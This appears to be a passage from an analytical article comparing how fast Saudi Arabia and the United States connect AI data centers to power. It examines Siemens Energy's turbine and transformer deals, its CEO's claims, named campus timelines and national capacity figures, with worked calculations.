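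This is the best argument for Saudi Energy's seven-year framework with Siemens Energy, which the company disclosed on 30 November. It covers reactors as well as transformers, according to MEED's *Siemens Energy signs $1.5bn Saudi grid deal* (2026). Reactors are coils that steady the grid's voltage.

The framework still covers only part of what the kingdom needs:

€1.4 billion ÷ 7 = €200 million a year

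That would buy 40 large transformers a year, assuming they cost €5 million each. Saudi Energy energized 49 transmission substations in the first half of 2026. If it keeps up that pace and each substation needs two transformers, it will need nearly 200 a year, about five times as many. Some will be smaller and cheaper, but Saudi Energy will have to keep buying from other manufacturers.

Siemens Energy is also building a factory for large transformers in Dammam. Bruch said it would be one of the company's main transformer plants worldwide and would make units for the 380-kilovolt lines that form the backbone of the Saudi grid. He did not say how many it would make a year. The factory will also export, so not all of its transformers will stay in Saudi Arabia. But local buyers will not have to wait for transformers to arrive by sea, and they can watch the quality tests without flying to Europe.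 The wait may also shorten in the United States, since Holt said many of the company's expansions around the world would open in 2027.

### Did Saudi Arabia get in early?

Hussein Shoukry, who runs Siemens Energy's Middle East business, said in November 2026 that Saudi Arabia had secured much of the company's turbine capacity early and that the United Arab Emirates, Oman and others had followed, Salman reported.

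The order dates support him. In February Shoukry had said that Saudi Arabia had about 13 GW under contract or construction with his company, including 7.6 GW of newly signed gas plants, as Gnana, in *Siemens Energy looks to Iraq and Syria for grid expansions*, reported. The 7.6 GW matches the combined size of the four Saudi plants that will use Siemens Energy's turbines:

3.96 GW + 3.6 GW = 7.56 GW

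The company announced those orders in June 2024 and March 2025. By February 2026 it had still signed nothing new in the Emirates. In June 2026, Abu Dhabi chose Siemens Energy's turbines for the 2.6 GW Taweelah C plant (Mishra, 2026, *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*), and the company confirmed another 2.6 GW for two plants in Oman.

Ordering early may have saved money as well as time. The contract for Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 came to about $380,000 per megawatt, and the one for Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2, nine months later, to about $440,000. Both included 25 years of maintenance. The second pair may have had a more expensive design, but the 17% increase fits what the company has told investors about prices.

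"Much of the capacity" is too strong if Shoukry meant the company's worldwide production. The turbines for the 13 GW would make up little more than a fifth of the 60 GW backlog even if none had left the factory, and some already had. But 13 GW is a lot for a country of Saudi Arabia's size, equal to about 17% of its summer peak demand. American peak demand is roughly 750 GW, so American buyers would need about 125 GW on order to match that share.

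Siemens Energy also makes some of the kingdom's turbines locally. It built the first turbine for Qassim 2 in Saudi Arabia and was making the next two there in April 2025, according to MEED. Local assembly still depends on deliveries of blades and vanes, which probably come from the same foundries that supply the company's other factories.

*Speed as Strategy* (Larson, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy and Elsewedy Electric built a 1,179 MW plant at Rabigh in 14 months to beat a summer power shortage. This separate project is the most striking evidence that Saudi buyers can get turbines quickly, since the Saudi plants described earlier needed two to three years just to reach first power. To build that fast, the companies probably had turbines on hand or moved the project up the schedule. Every new plant is unlikely to get the same treatment, because moving one customer ahead makes another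 wait.

The head start also does little for a plant not yet ordered. If Saudi Arabia ordered one now and received the turbines in 2029, it would probably get the first power in 2030. An American utility ordering the same turbines on the same day would face a similar wait, unless Siemens Energy favored one of the two buyers.

#### Who gets priority?

Bruch said that his company's plans set aside a share of its production for Saudi Arabia, but he did not say how large a share. American data centers can pay more. Carnegie estimates that getting power six months earlier is worth about $2.5 million per megawatt, while Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 cost about $1.1 million per megawatt in total. An American owner could pay three times that much for a whole power plant to gain six months and still come out ahead. Hang confirmed that customers pay extra for early delivery and that prices are especially strong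 for data centers.

It makes sense for Siemens Energy to reserve some production capacity for Saudi Arabia even at a lower price, although selling every early slot to American technology companies would bring in more profit this year. A utility runs its turbines for decades and pays for repairs throughout, while a data center that builds its own plant may hardly use it after the grid connection arrives, and then needs much less maintenance. A state that orders several gigawatts every few years is also a customer worth keeping in case the AI boom ends. An American buyer in a hurry may still get the next free slot.

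Siemens Energy can also ease the competition by making more turbines. It is expanding production in the United States, which Bruch said would add about a fifth to its global capacity for large turbines, as Steitz and Kearney reported for Reuters in February 2026. The company's largest turbine factory, in Berlin, could then supply more customers in Europe and the Middle East instead of exporting to America. With the assumed global capacity of 20 GW a year, the expansion would add about 4 GW a year, enough for two plants the size of Rumah 2.

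### Are 99% of the buyers utilities?

Bruch said in June that data centers accounted for about a quarter of the gas turbine backlog, or 15 of the 60 GW. He put the US share of the world market at 40%, which is 40 to 48 GW if that market is 100 to 120 GW. In November, Shoukry said utilities accounted for 99% of demand. If he had meant worldwide demand, data centers would have had almost no turbines on order five months after Bruch's statement.

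Shoukry was most likely talking about the Middle East. Suppose that the region makes up a quarter of the backlog and that data centers buy 1% of the turbines there. Their share in the rest of the world, *x*, would have to satisfy:

25% × 1% + 75% × *x* = 25%

*x* = 33%

Data centers would then account for a third of the backlog outside the Middle East. This is consistent with the company's April to June results, in which data center operators and Middle Eastern customers together placed about half of its gas turbine orders.

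The two men may also have counted differently. A Saudi data center buys electricity from the grid, so a utility or power developer orders the turbine and Shoukry can count it as utility demand. An American data center that generates its own power orders the turbine itself. Gulf data centers could therefore still need a lot of power even if Shoukry's 99% figure is right. In February he cited projections that they would need 3 to 10 GW of extra gas-fired capacity within four to five years.

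When a Saudi utility orders turbines, the government decides which customers get the electricity, whereas an American company that buys its own turbine can keep all the power. Sharing each turbine among many customers uses it more efficiently, but a Saudi data center then depends on the government continuing to treat AI as a priority.

### What Bruch has to gain

Siemens Energy has so much business in both countries that it would profit whichever of them was faster.

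| | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power business, February 2026 | About 20 GW installed and 13 GW under contract or construction | About 20 GW ordered or reserved for data centers alone |
| New investment | About $150 million | $1 billion |
| Main new grid factory | Large transformers in Dammam | Grid equipment in Mississippi, due in 2028 |
| Bruch's description | A model of strategic planning (October 2026) | "The hottest electricity market in the world" (February 2026) |

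The American investment is nearly seven times as large. When Bruch announced that investment, the United States provided 22% of the company's sales, and it had brought in more orders than any other country the year before. His remark about the hottest market is consistent with what he said in Dammam, because he was describing demand, and high demand is one reason American developers have to wait.

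His interests in Saudi Arabia were more immediate on the day of the interview. He said his company was in talks about new Saudi gas plants, and it must already have been negotiating the framework with Saudi Energy. He had nothing to lose by praising the government's planning, and the praise may have pleased the people who award the contracts.

The CEO also risked little in America. Developers there already know that the grid is slow, and some buy gas turbines for that reason, so a faster grid would be worse for this part of his business.

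Bruch has been blunter about Germany, his own country. In June he warned that it risked falling behind on data centers, with consequences for its prosperity, according to DPA's *Siemens Energy chief warns Germany is lagging on data centres* (2026). The American company Edgeconnex had just halted a data center near Frankfurt after residents objected to the gas-fired plant that would have powered it. "Frankly, things like this leave me at a loss," Bruch said. Germany has just under 3 GW of data centers, about what Saudi Arabia hopes to have by 2030, but only around 500 MW of Germany's capacity is for AI.

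If governments in all three countries acted on Bruch's argument, they would build more of what his company sells. His praise for Saudi planning and his criticism of German delays both support more orders in those countries. This doesn't make him wrong. In the Frankfurt case, local opposition did stop a project, and ordering early did get Saudi Arabia a good place in the schedule.

His job also gives him information that most outside analysts lack. He can find out which customers have paid for reservations, which power plants are ready for their turbines and which have asked to postpone delivery. If Saudi sites were regularly late, his managers would notice because finished machines would sit in storage. His opinion on the speed of building power plants and ordering grid equipment therefore deserves some weight.

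Bruch is much less likely to know how long a 200 MW data center waits for its own grid connection. The local utility knows that, and Siemens Energy may deal only with the utility. He could still test part of his claim by publishing the promised and actual delivery dates for the same class of turbine in both countries, though his customers would probably object.

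## How long data centers have taken to get power in each country

Neither country publishes a list of when data centers requested and received power. The best substitutes are the dates that developers, utilities and reporters have given for named sites. Few developers reveal when they applied for a grid connection. "First power" below usually means the first public sign that computers were running, which may come months after the utility energized the site.

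In the table, A marks a date that has been achieved and P a date that somebody promised, including promises whose date has passed.

| Site | Size | Announced | Work began | First power | Full power | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each at first | Aug 2025 (A) | By Aug 2025 (A) | Q2 2026 (P) | No date | Presumably grid |
| Humain, MIS project | 50 MW, later raised to 250 MW | Dec 2025 (A) | Contract signed Feb 2026 (A) | Feb 2027 (P) | No date for 250 MW | Presumably grid |
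| Humain, Al-Saad | First 100 MW of 6 GW | Dec 2025 (A) | No date | No date | Nov 2029 (P) for the campus | Grid |
| DataVolt and Humain, Oxagon | First 100 MW of 360 MW | Feb 2025 (A) | Aug 2026 (A) | Oct 2027 or 2028 (P) | No date for 360 MW | Partly renewables |
| xAI, Memphis | About 150 MW at first | June 2024 (A) | About May 2024 (A) | July 2024 (A) | Sept 2024 (A) | On-site gas, then mostly grid |
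| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | July 2024 (A) | June 2024 (A) | By Sept 2025 (A) | Mid-2026 (P) | Grid and on-site gas |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 2.2 GW | April 2024 (A) | 2024 (A) | By Oct 2025 (A) | No date | Grid |
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2 GW or more | Dec 2024 (A) | Dec 2024 (A) | Late 2028 (P) from new plants | 2030 (P) for 2 GW | New gas plants on the grid |
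| Digital Realty, Santa Clara, California | 48 MW | Applied 2019 (A) | Before Nov 2025 (A) | None by Nov 2025 | 2028 (P) | Grid |

All the first-power dates marked A are for American sites. This is partly because Humain has existed only since May 2025, but the Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle campuses all had computers running within about a year and a half of being announced, and Humain's first two sites have now had 15 months.

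### Why Humain's first sites are late

In August 2025 Humain had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected both sites to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). What Humain has since announced is much smaller, or has no stated size:

- Its Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW in operation on 1 September 2026.
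- AMD systems were serving customers by 31 August, according to AMD (2026), which gave no figure in megawatts.
- In February Humain was installing 1,024 Qualcomm chips, with the software company Adobe as the first customer, as Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*, reported. Chips of this type draw up to about 150 watts each, so all of them together need well under 1 MW.

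The AMD cluster could be large, but the two sites are very unlikely to have reached 200 MW. The November 2025 US licence covers enough chips for a site of about 91 MW.

The wait for US permission to import chips explains the first part of the delay. Humain did not yet have that permission when Amin gave his date, and he said the schedule depended on "the approval of the US government", according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips in new Saudi Arabia AI* (2025). But the first licensed chips arrived six months before the end of the promised quarter, so a licence problem can't explain why Humain's Nvidia cloud was still so small in September.

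Unfinished buildings are a more likely reason. On 15 February 2026, Humain signed a 12-month design-and-build contract with Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Riyadh technology company, according to Middle East AI News' *MIS signs $500M AI data centre contract with HUMAIN* (2026). In October, an Egyptian and Indian joint venture won the contract to build another data center in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). That contract is worth about $200 million, enough for roughly 20 MW at the price of around $10 million per megawatt that Humain is paying for its other buildings. It is not clear whether either contract is for the sites Amin described in 2025, but a company with 200 MW of finished space would have had less need to hire builders in 2026.

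The war may also have caused delays. In early March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment as the kingdom reins in fiscal*. Humain says its roll-out is on track despite the fighting, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. That statement can only refer to Humain's targets for 2030 and later, because the second quarter of 2026 had already passed.

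Nobody involved has publicly blamed electricity for the delay in Riyadh or Dammam, but there is one hint that it might have been the cause. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a press release, reports that tenders went out in the first half of 2026 for two substations and a 2,000 MVA bulk supply point, a large station that feeds smaller ones. It treats the work as a precondition for Humain's demand. The equipment's size (MVA is close to megawatts here) is a much better match for Al-Saad, where the first phase consists of two plots of 1 GW each. If the equipment was instead meant for sites due to open the same quarter, the grid work was far too late.

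So the delay is evidence against Saudi Arabia as a place to open an AI data center quickly, but it barely weakens Bruch's claim about power. It doesn't support his claim either, because a connection that nobody is ready to use can't show how fast the utility can connect a data center.

American cloud companies seem to be keeping closer to their Saudi dates. Amazon announced in 2024 that it would open a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers serving one area, in 2026. In September 2026 it was on track to open in December, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Microsoft gave November 2026 as the date for its region in the Eastern Province. Neither company has said how much power its buildings use. The buildings are probably far smaller than an AI campus, so they are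 better evidence that the utility can serve ordinary data centers on time than that it can do the same for AI campuses.

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's neighbor, is a closer comparison. Khazna, a state-backed developer in Abu Dhabi, told Fattah and colleagues that it would deliver the first 200 MW of a 5 GW AI campus in the fourth quarter of 2026. The Emirates announced the campus in May 2025, and the US government has since let its main backer buy advanced chips without a licence for each purchase. If Khazna meets its date, the Emirates will have gone from announcement to 200 MW in about 19 months, during a war.

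### Al-Saad and the 13-month promise at Oxagon

Al-Saad is still at an early stage, despite the size of its planned campus. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026) describes six plots of 1 GW on 24 square kilometers of land about 130 km east of Riyadh, at a cost of $48 billion. Humain announced the plan in December 2025 and asked for bids on the infrastructure by May 2026. It picked a contractor in September, on terms that involve the contractor before the design is finished, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

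In October Humain invited bids to build the first data center, with 100 MW of capacity and an option to double it, at an estimated cost of $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain has not announced an opening date. If it awards the contract in early 2027 and construction takes the 12 to 24 months that Rabobank expects, the building will be ready between early 2028 and early 2029. The transmission company signed the connection agreement in September 2026, so it would have at least 16 months to connect the site. Sixteen months would be quick for a new 100 MW connection in much of the United States, but Saudi Energy may manage it because planning started before the building contract.

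The November 2029 completion date can't apply to all 6 GW. Meeting it would require building nearly 2 GW a year from now on, while Humain aims for only 1.9 GW in the whole country by 2030. The date probably applies to the roads, utility corridors and other shared works.

The first 100 MW at Oxagon has two conflicting target dates. In NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW of a 360MW AI* (2026), DataVolt and its partners said they expected it in 2028. A week later, in early September 2026, DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, said the company would complete it within 13 months, which would be about October 2027. He called that the fastest in the world for such a facility (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*).

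Both could be true. DataVolt might finish the building and its electrical systems in October 2027, but someone would then have to install and test the chips before customers could use them. Customers would get access three to 14 months later, depending on when in 2028 the chips were ready. The 2028 date is safer for customers to plan around.

DataVolt's February 2025 agreement with NEOM promised a first phase by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The companies now define the first phase as 360 MW and promise only 100 MW of it for that year. A shortage of electricity probably didn't cause the delay. Construction started 18 months after the agreement, and in September Martin said DataVolt was still "close to" securing its financing. Nanda also said he expected no trouble getting chips.

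DataVolt's 13 months would be slower than xAI's roughly four months in Memphis, though xAI started with an existing factory. At Abilene, builders started on open land and had the first two buildings running about 15 months later. Those buildings were designed for roughly twice as much power as DataVolt's first 100 MW. If everything went right, DataVolt would beat Abilene's time by about two months, while building on a remote coast where it has never built before.

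### Where the American campuses got their power

The Memphis site shows how much the time to get power depends on whether it is measured until the chips are online or until the grid can supply them. xAI had its 100,000 chips online by early September 2024. The city utility had raised the old factory's small grid connection to 50 MW by August, and a new substation brought it to 150 MW in May 2025. Turbines on the site supplied the rest of the power for about nine months.

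Getting 150 MW of grid power in a year is still far quicker than the 36 to 84 months Rabobank gives. High-voltage lines already ran nearby, and xAI paid for the substation. Memphis is also more like Saudi Arabia than Virginia because a government-owned utility, the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, generates the region's electricity and doesn't need a state commission's approval to supply a large customer.

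Abilene looks quick for another reason. Crusoe, the company building the campus, started work in June 2024 and announced that its first two buildings were live at the end of September 2025. But the landowner, Lancium, had announced a large campus there in late 2021, originally with cryptocurrency mining in mind, and had spent the years in between preparing the site and its grid connection. Counting from its announcement gives about 46 months:

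Late 2021 to September 2025 = about 46 months

June 2024 to September 2025 = 15 months

OpenAI and Oracle avoided the extra 31-month wait because another company had already waited for the connection. Saudi Energy is trying to spare its customers a similar wait by building substations ahead of demand. In the United States, a private company took the risk of ending up with a connection that nobody wanted.

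Amazon announced its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, in April 2024 and opened it in October 2025, with nearly half a million of its own AI chips installed there and at related sites. Those chips probably need several hundred megawatts, about as much as all the data centers in Saudi Arabia. The local utility supplies the power from the ordinary grid. Amazon must have talked to the utility before April 2024, so the wait was longer than 18 months, but this case is hard to reconcile with the idea that an American developer needs at least three years to get large amounts of grid power.

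Meta's campus in Louisiana is the best American match for the Saudi system. The region had too little spare generation, so the utility Entergy asked the state in the fall of 2024 to approve three new gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW. Regulators agreed in August 2025, and the first two plants are due in late 2028, about four years after the application. Saudi Arabia's Nairyah 2 plant is due to take 50 months from the request for bids to completion. When a data center needs a new gas plant, the two countries therefore take about the same time. Both plans still depend on turbines arriving on schedule.

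#### Finished buildings without electricity

Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a 48 MW data center in Santa Clara, California. Six years later, in November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the building stood empty because the city's utility could not supply it with power. A second 48 MW building nearby, owned by Stack Infrastructure, was also waiting for power. The utility is spending about $450 million to upgrade its grid and expects to finish in 2028.

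Here the cause is plainly electricity. If both buildings were worth as much per megawatt as the one in Carnegie's estimate, a year's delay would cost their owners:

96 MW × $5 million = $480 million

That is more than the cost of the whole upgrade. The true loss is probably smaller, because Carnegie's figure is for an expensive AI site, but the owners would still have gained a great deal by helping to pay for an earlier start. But the upgrade serves the whole city, and a single developer has little reason to pay for lines that its competitors will also use. Saudi Arabia has one main grid company and a state lender, so it is better placed to solve that problem.

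No comparable Saudi case has come to light. This weakly supports Bruch's claim, but a state-backed developer would be reluctant to complain about a state-owned utility, and few Saudi AI data centers are complete enough to be waiting for power.

### Why the famous sites mislead

Reporters write about data centers that open. Suppose that waits in some country are spread evenly between 12 and 84 months, and that someone looks today at every project that applied three years ago. A third of them are running, after waits of 12 to 36 months:

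Average wait of the running projects: (12 + 36) ÷ 2 = 24 months

Average wait of all the projects: (12 + 84) ÷ 2 = 48 months

Listing only the successful projects would halve the apparent wait, even if every date were correct. The American half of the table has this bias because Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle are famous for being fast, and their owners could pay almost any price for speed. A developer with less money and a site in Northern Virginia should expect a wait closer to Santa Clara's.

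The Saudi half has a different bias. Nearly all of its entries are promises, and developers rarely promise slow schedules. The sites also belong to Humain or its partners, so they get whatever priority the state can give. A foreign company building alone might wait longer, but no public record shows how long such companies have waited. The fairest comparison would cover every request for 50 MW or more that each country received in the same year, including those that developers abandoned. Utilities have that information but don't publish it.

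### How much each country has running

The most widely quoted total for Saudi Arabia's data center capacity is 467 MW. It comes from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026), which gives 68 MW for 2021, 440 MW for 2025 and 467 MW for the first quarter of 2026. Al-Kinani dates the same figure to early 2023, which must be a mistake, since capacity would then have fallen to 440 MW by 2025. The ministry still used the first-quarter figure in August, in *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy Through Advanced Digital* (2026).

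Other counts are lower. Barakat, writing for S&P Global, put the country's IT capacity at 222 MW in the first quarter of 2025. The ministry itself had given 300 MW for 2025, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi Arabia leads MENA with 86% of regional data center capacity*. Those two figures may describe the same buildings:

222 MW × 1.3 for cooling and other overheads = 289 MW

If so, the ministry counts the supply to the whole site, and 467 MW would be about 360 MW of IT capacity. The ministry's regional comparisons are less reliable, because the 86% share in that headline contradicts both Barakat's finding that the Emirates had more capacity than Saudi Arabia and the 47% share of the Middle East and North Africa that Al-Kinani reports.

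The total also shows that some announced capacity was still only planned. In January 2026 the government announced the launch of Hexagon, a data center in Riyadh for its own use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *With a 480MW Facility, Saudi Arabia Becomes the World’s Largest Government Data* (2026) gave its size as 480 MW, more than the combined capacity of every operating data center in the country. National capacity grew by only 27 MW that quarter, so nearly all of Hexagon must have been unbuilt.

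#### Five announcements of 250 MW

Humain's projects are easy to count twice because different partners announce the land, the building, the chips and the customer separately. El Chmouri and Sazonov (2026) reported in *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* that the MIS contract grew from 50 MW to 250 MW in August 2026. The AMD plan for 2027 is also for up to 250 MW, as are the Together AI deal, the state infrastructure fund's financing framework and the initial target of Humain's joint venture with the Saudi telecom company stc.

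These five add up to 1.25 GW, but some of them probably describe the same 250 MW, since AMD's chips may go into the buildings MIS is putting up. The original 50 MW of the MIS project is due in February 2027 and will be the first real test of whether Humain can open a large site on time. It was on schedule in August, and engineering work on the rest was due to start soon, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*.

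#### The pace the targets need

Saudi capacity grew by an average of 93 MW a year between 2021 and 2025. The first quarter of 2026 was slightly faster, at a yearly rate of 108 MW. From 467 MW in March 2026, there were 4.75 years left until the end of 2030:

| Target or forecast for 2030 | Capacity | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal | 1 GW | 112 MW |
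| National target in IT Business Net's table | 1.5 GW | 217 MW |
| National goal reported by Al-Kinani | 3 GW | 533 MW |

The consultants are in effect forecasting that the country will keep building at its current pace. To reach 3 GW, the country would have to build about five times as fast, and then faster still to reach 6.9 GW by 2034. Humain's goals are 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock. Humain would therefore have to supply most of the national growth, and its 2030 goal is larger than the 1.5 GW target. Humain's executives and the ministries may be working from different plans.

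Alvarez & Marsal is mainly concerned about financing rather than electricity. Delivering half of the announced capacity would require up to $32 billion of debt, probably more than Saudi banks would lend on their own, according to Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026).

American totals vary even more by source. The property firm CBRE counted growth of about 2.5 GW in the year to mid-2025, but only for space that landlords rent out in the main markets. In October 2025, 451 Research, part of S&P Global, expected the power that utilities supply to data centers to rise by about 14 GW in 2026, to 76 GW. Its total includes technology companies' own sites and cryptocurrency mines.

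On the narrow count, the United States added more than 20 times as much in a year as Saudi Arabia does at its current rate. On the broad one, the ratio is about 130. Population explains only part of this. Taking 340 million Americans and 36 million people in Saudi Arabia:

United States: 2.5 to 14 GW a year = 7 to 41 watts per person

Saudi Arabia: 108 MW a year = 3 watts per person

### Quick because it is small

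Saudi Arabia could still connect a given project sooner, partly because its total is low. Saudi Energy is energizing nearly 100 transmission substations a year. If a 100 MW data center needs one or two of them, the current growth in data centers takes up 1% or 2% of the utility's construction program. Planners can move such a project to the front with little effect on others. Even if data centers grew by 533 MW a year, they would need only about 5 to 11 substations annually.

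Data centers account for 30 of the 32 GW of demand growth that PJM expected by 2030. PJM therefore can't speed up data centers as a group by putting them ahead of other new customers, because connecting one data center sooner would mostly delay another.

The Saudi advantage shrinks as the projects grow. With 30% added for overheads, the full Al-Saad campus would draw 7.8 GW, which is 10% of Saudi Arabia's record peak demand but only about 1% of the American peak. A utility can fit 100 MW into a grid it is already expanding. To supply 7.8 GW, it would have to build more than four new plants the size of Nairyah 2, and the campus would have to wait for turbines as other buyers do.
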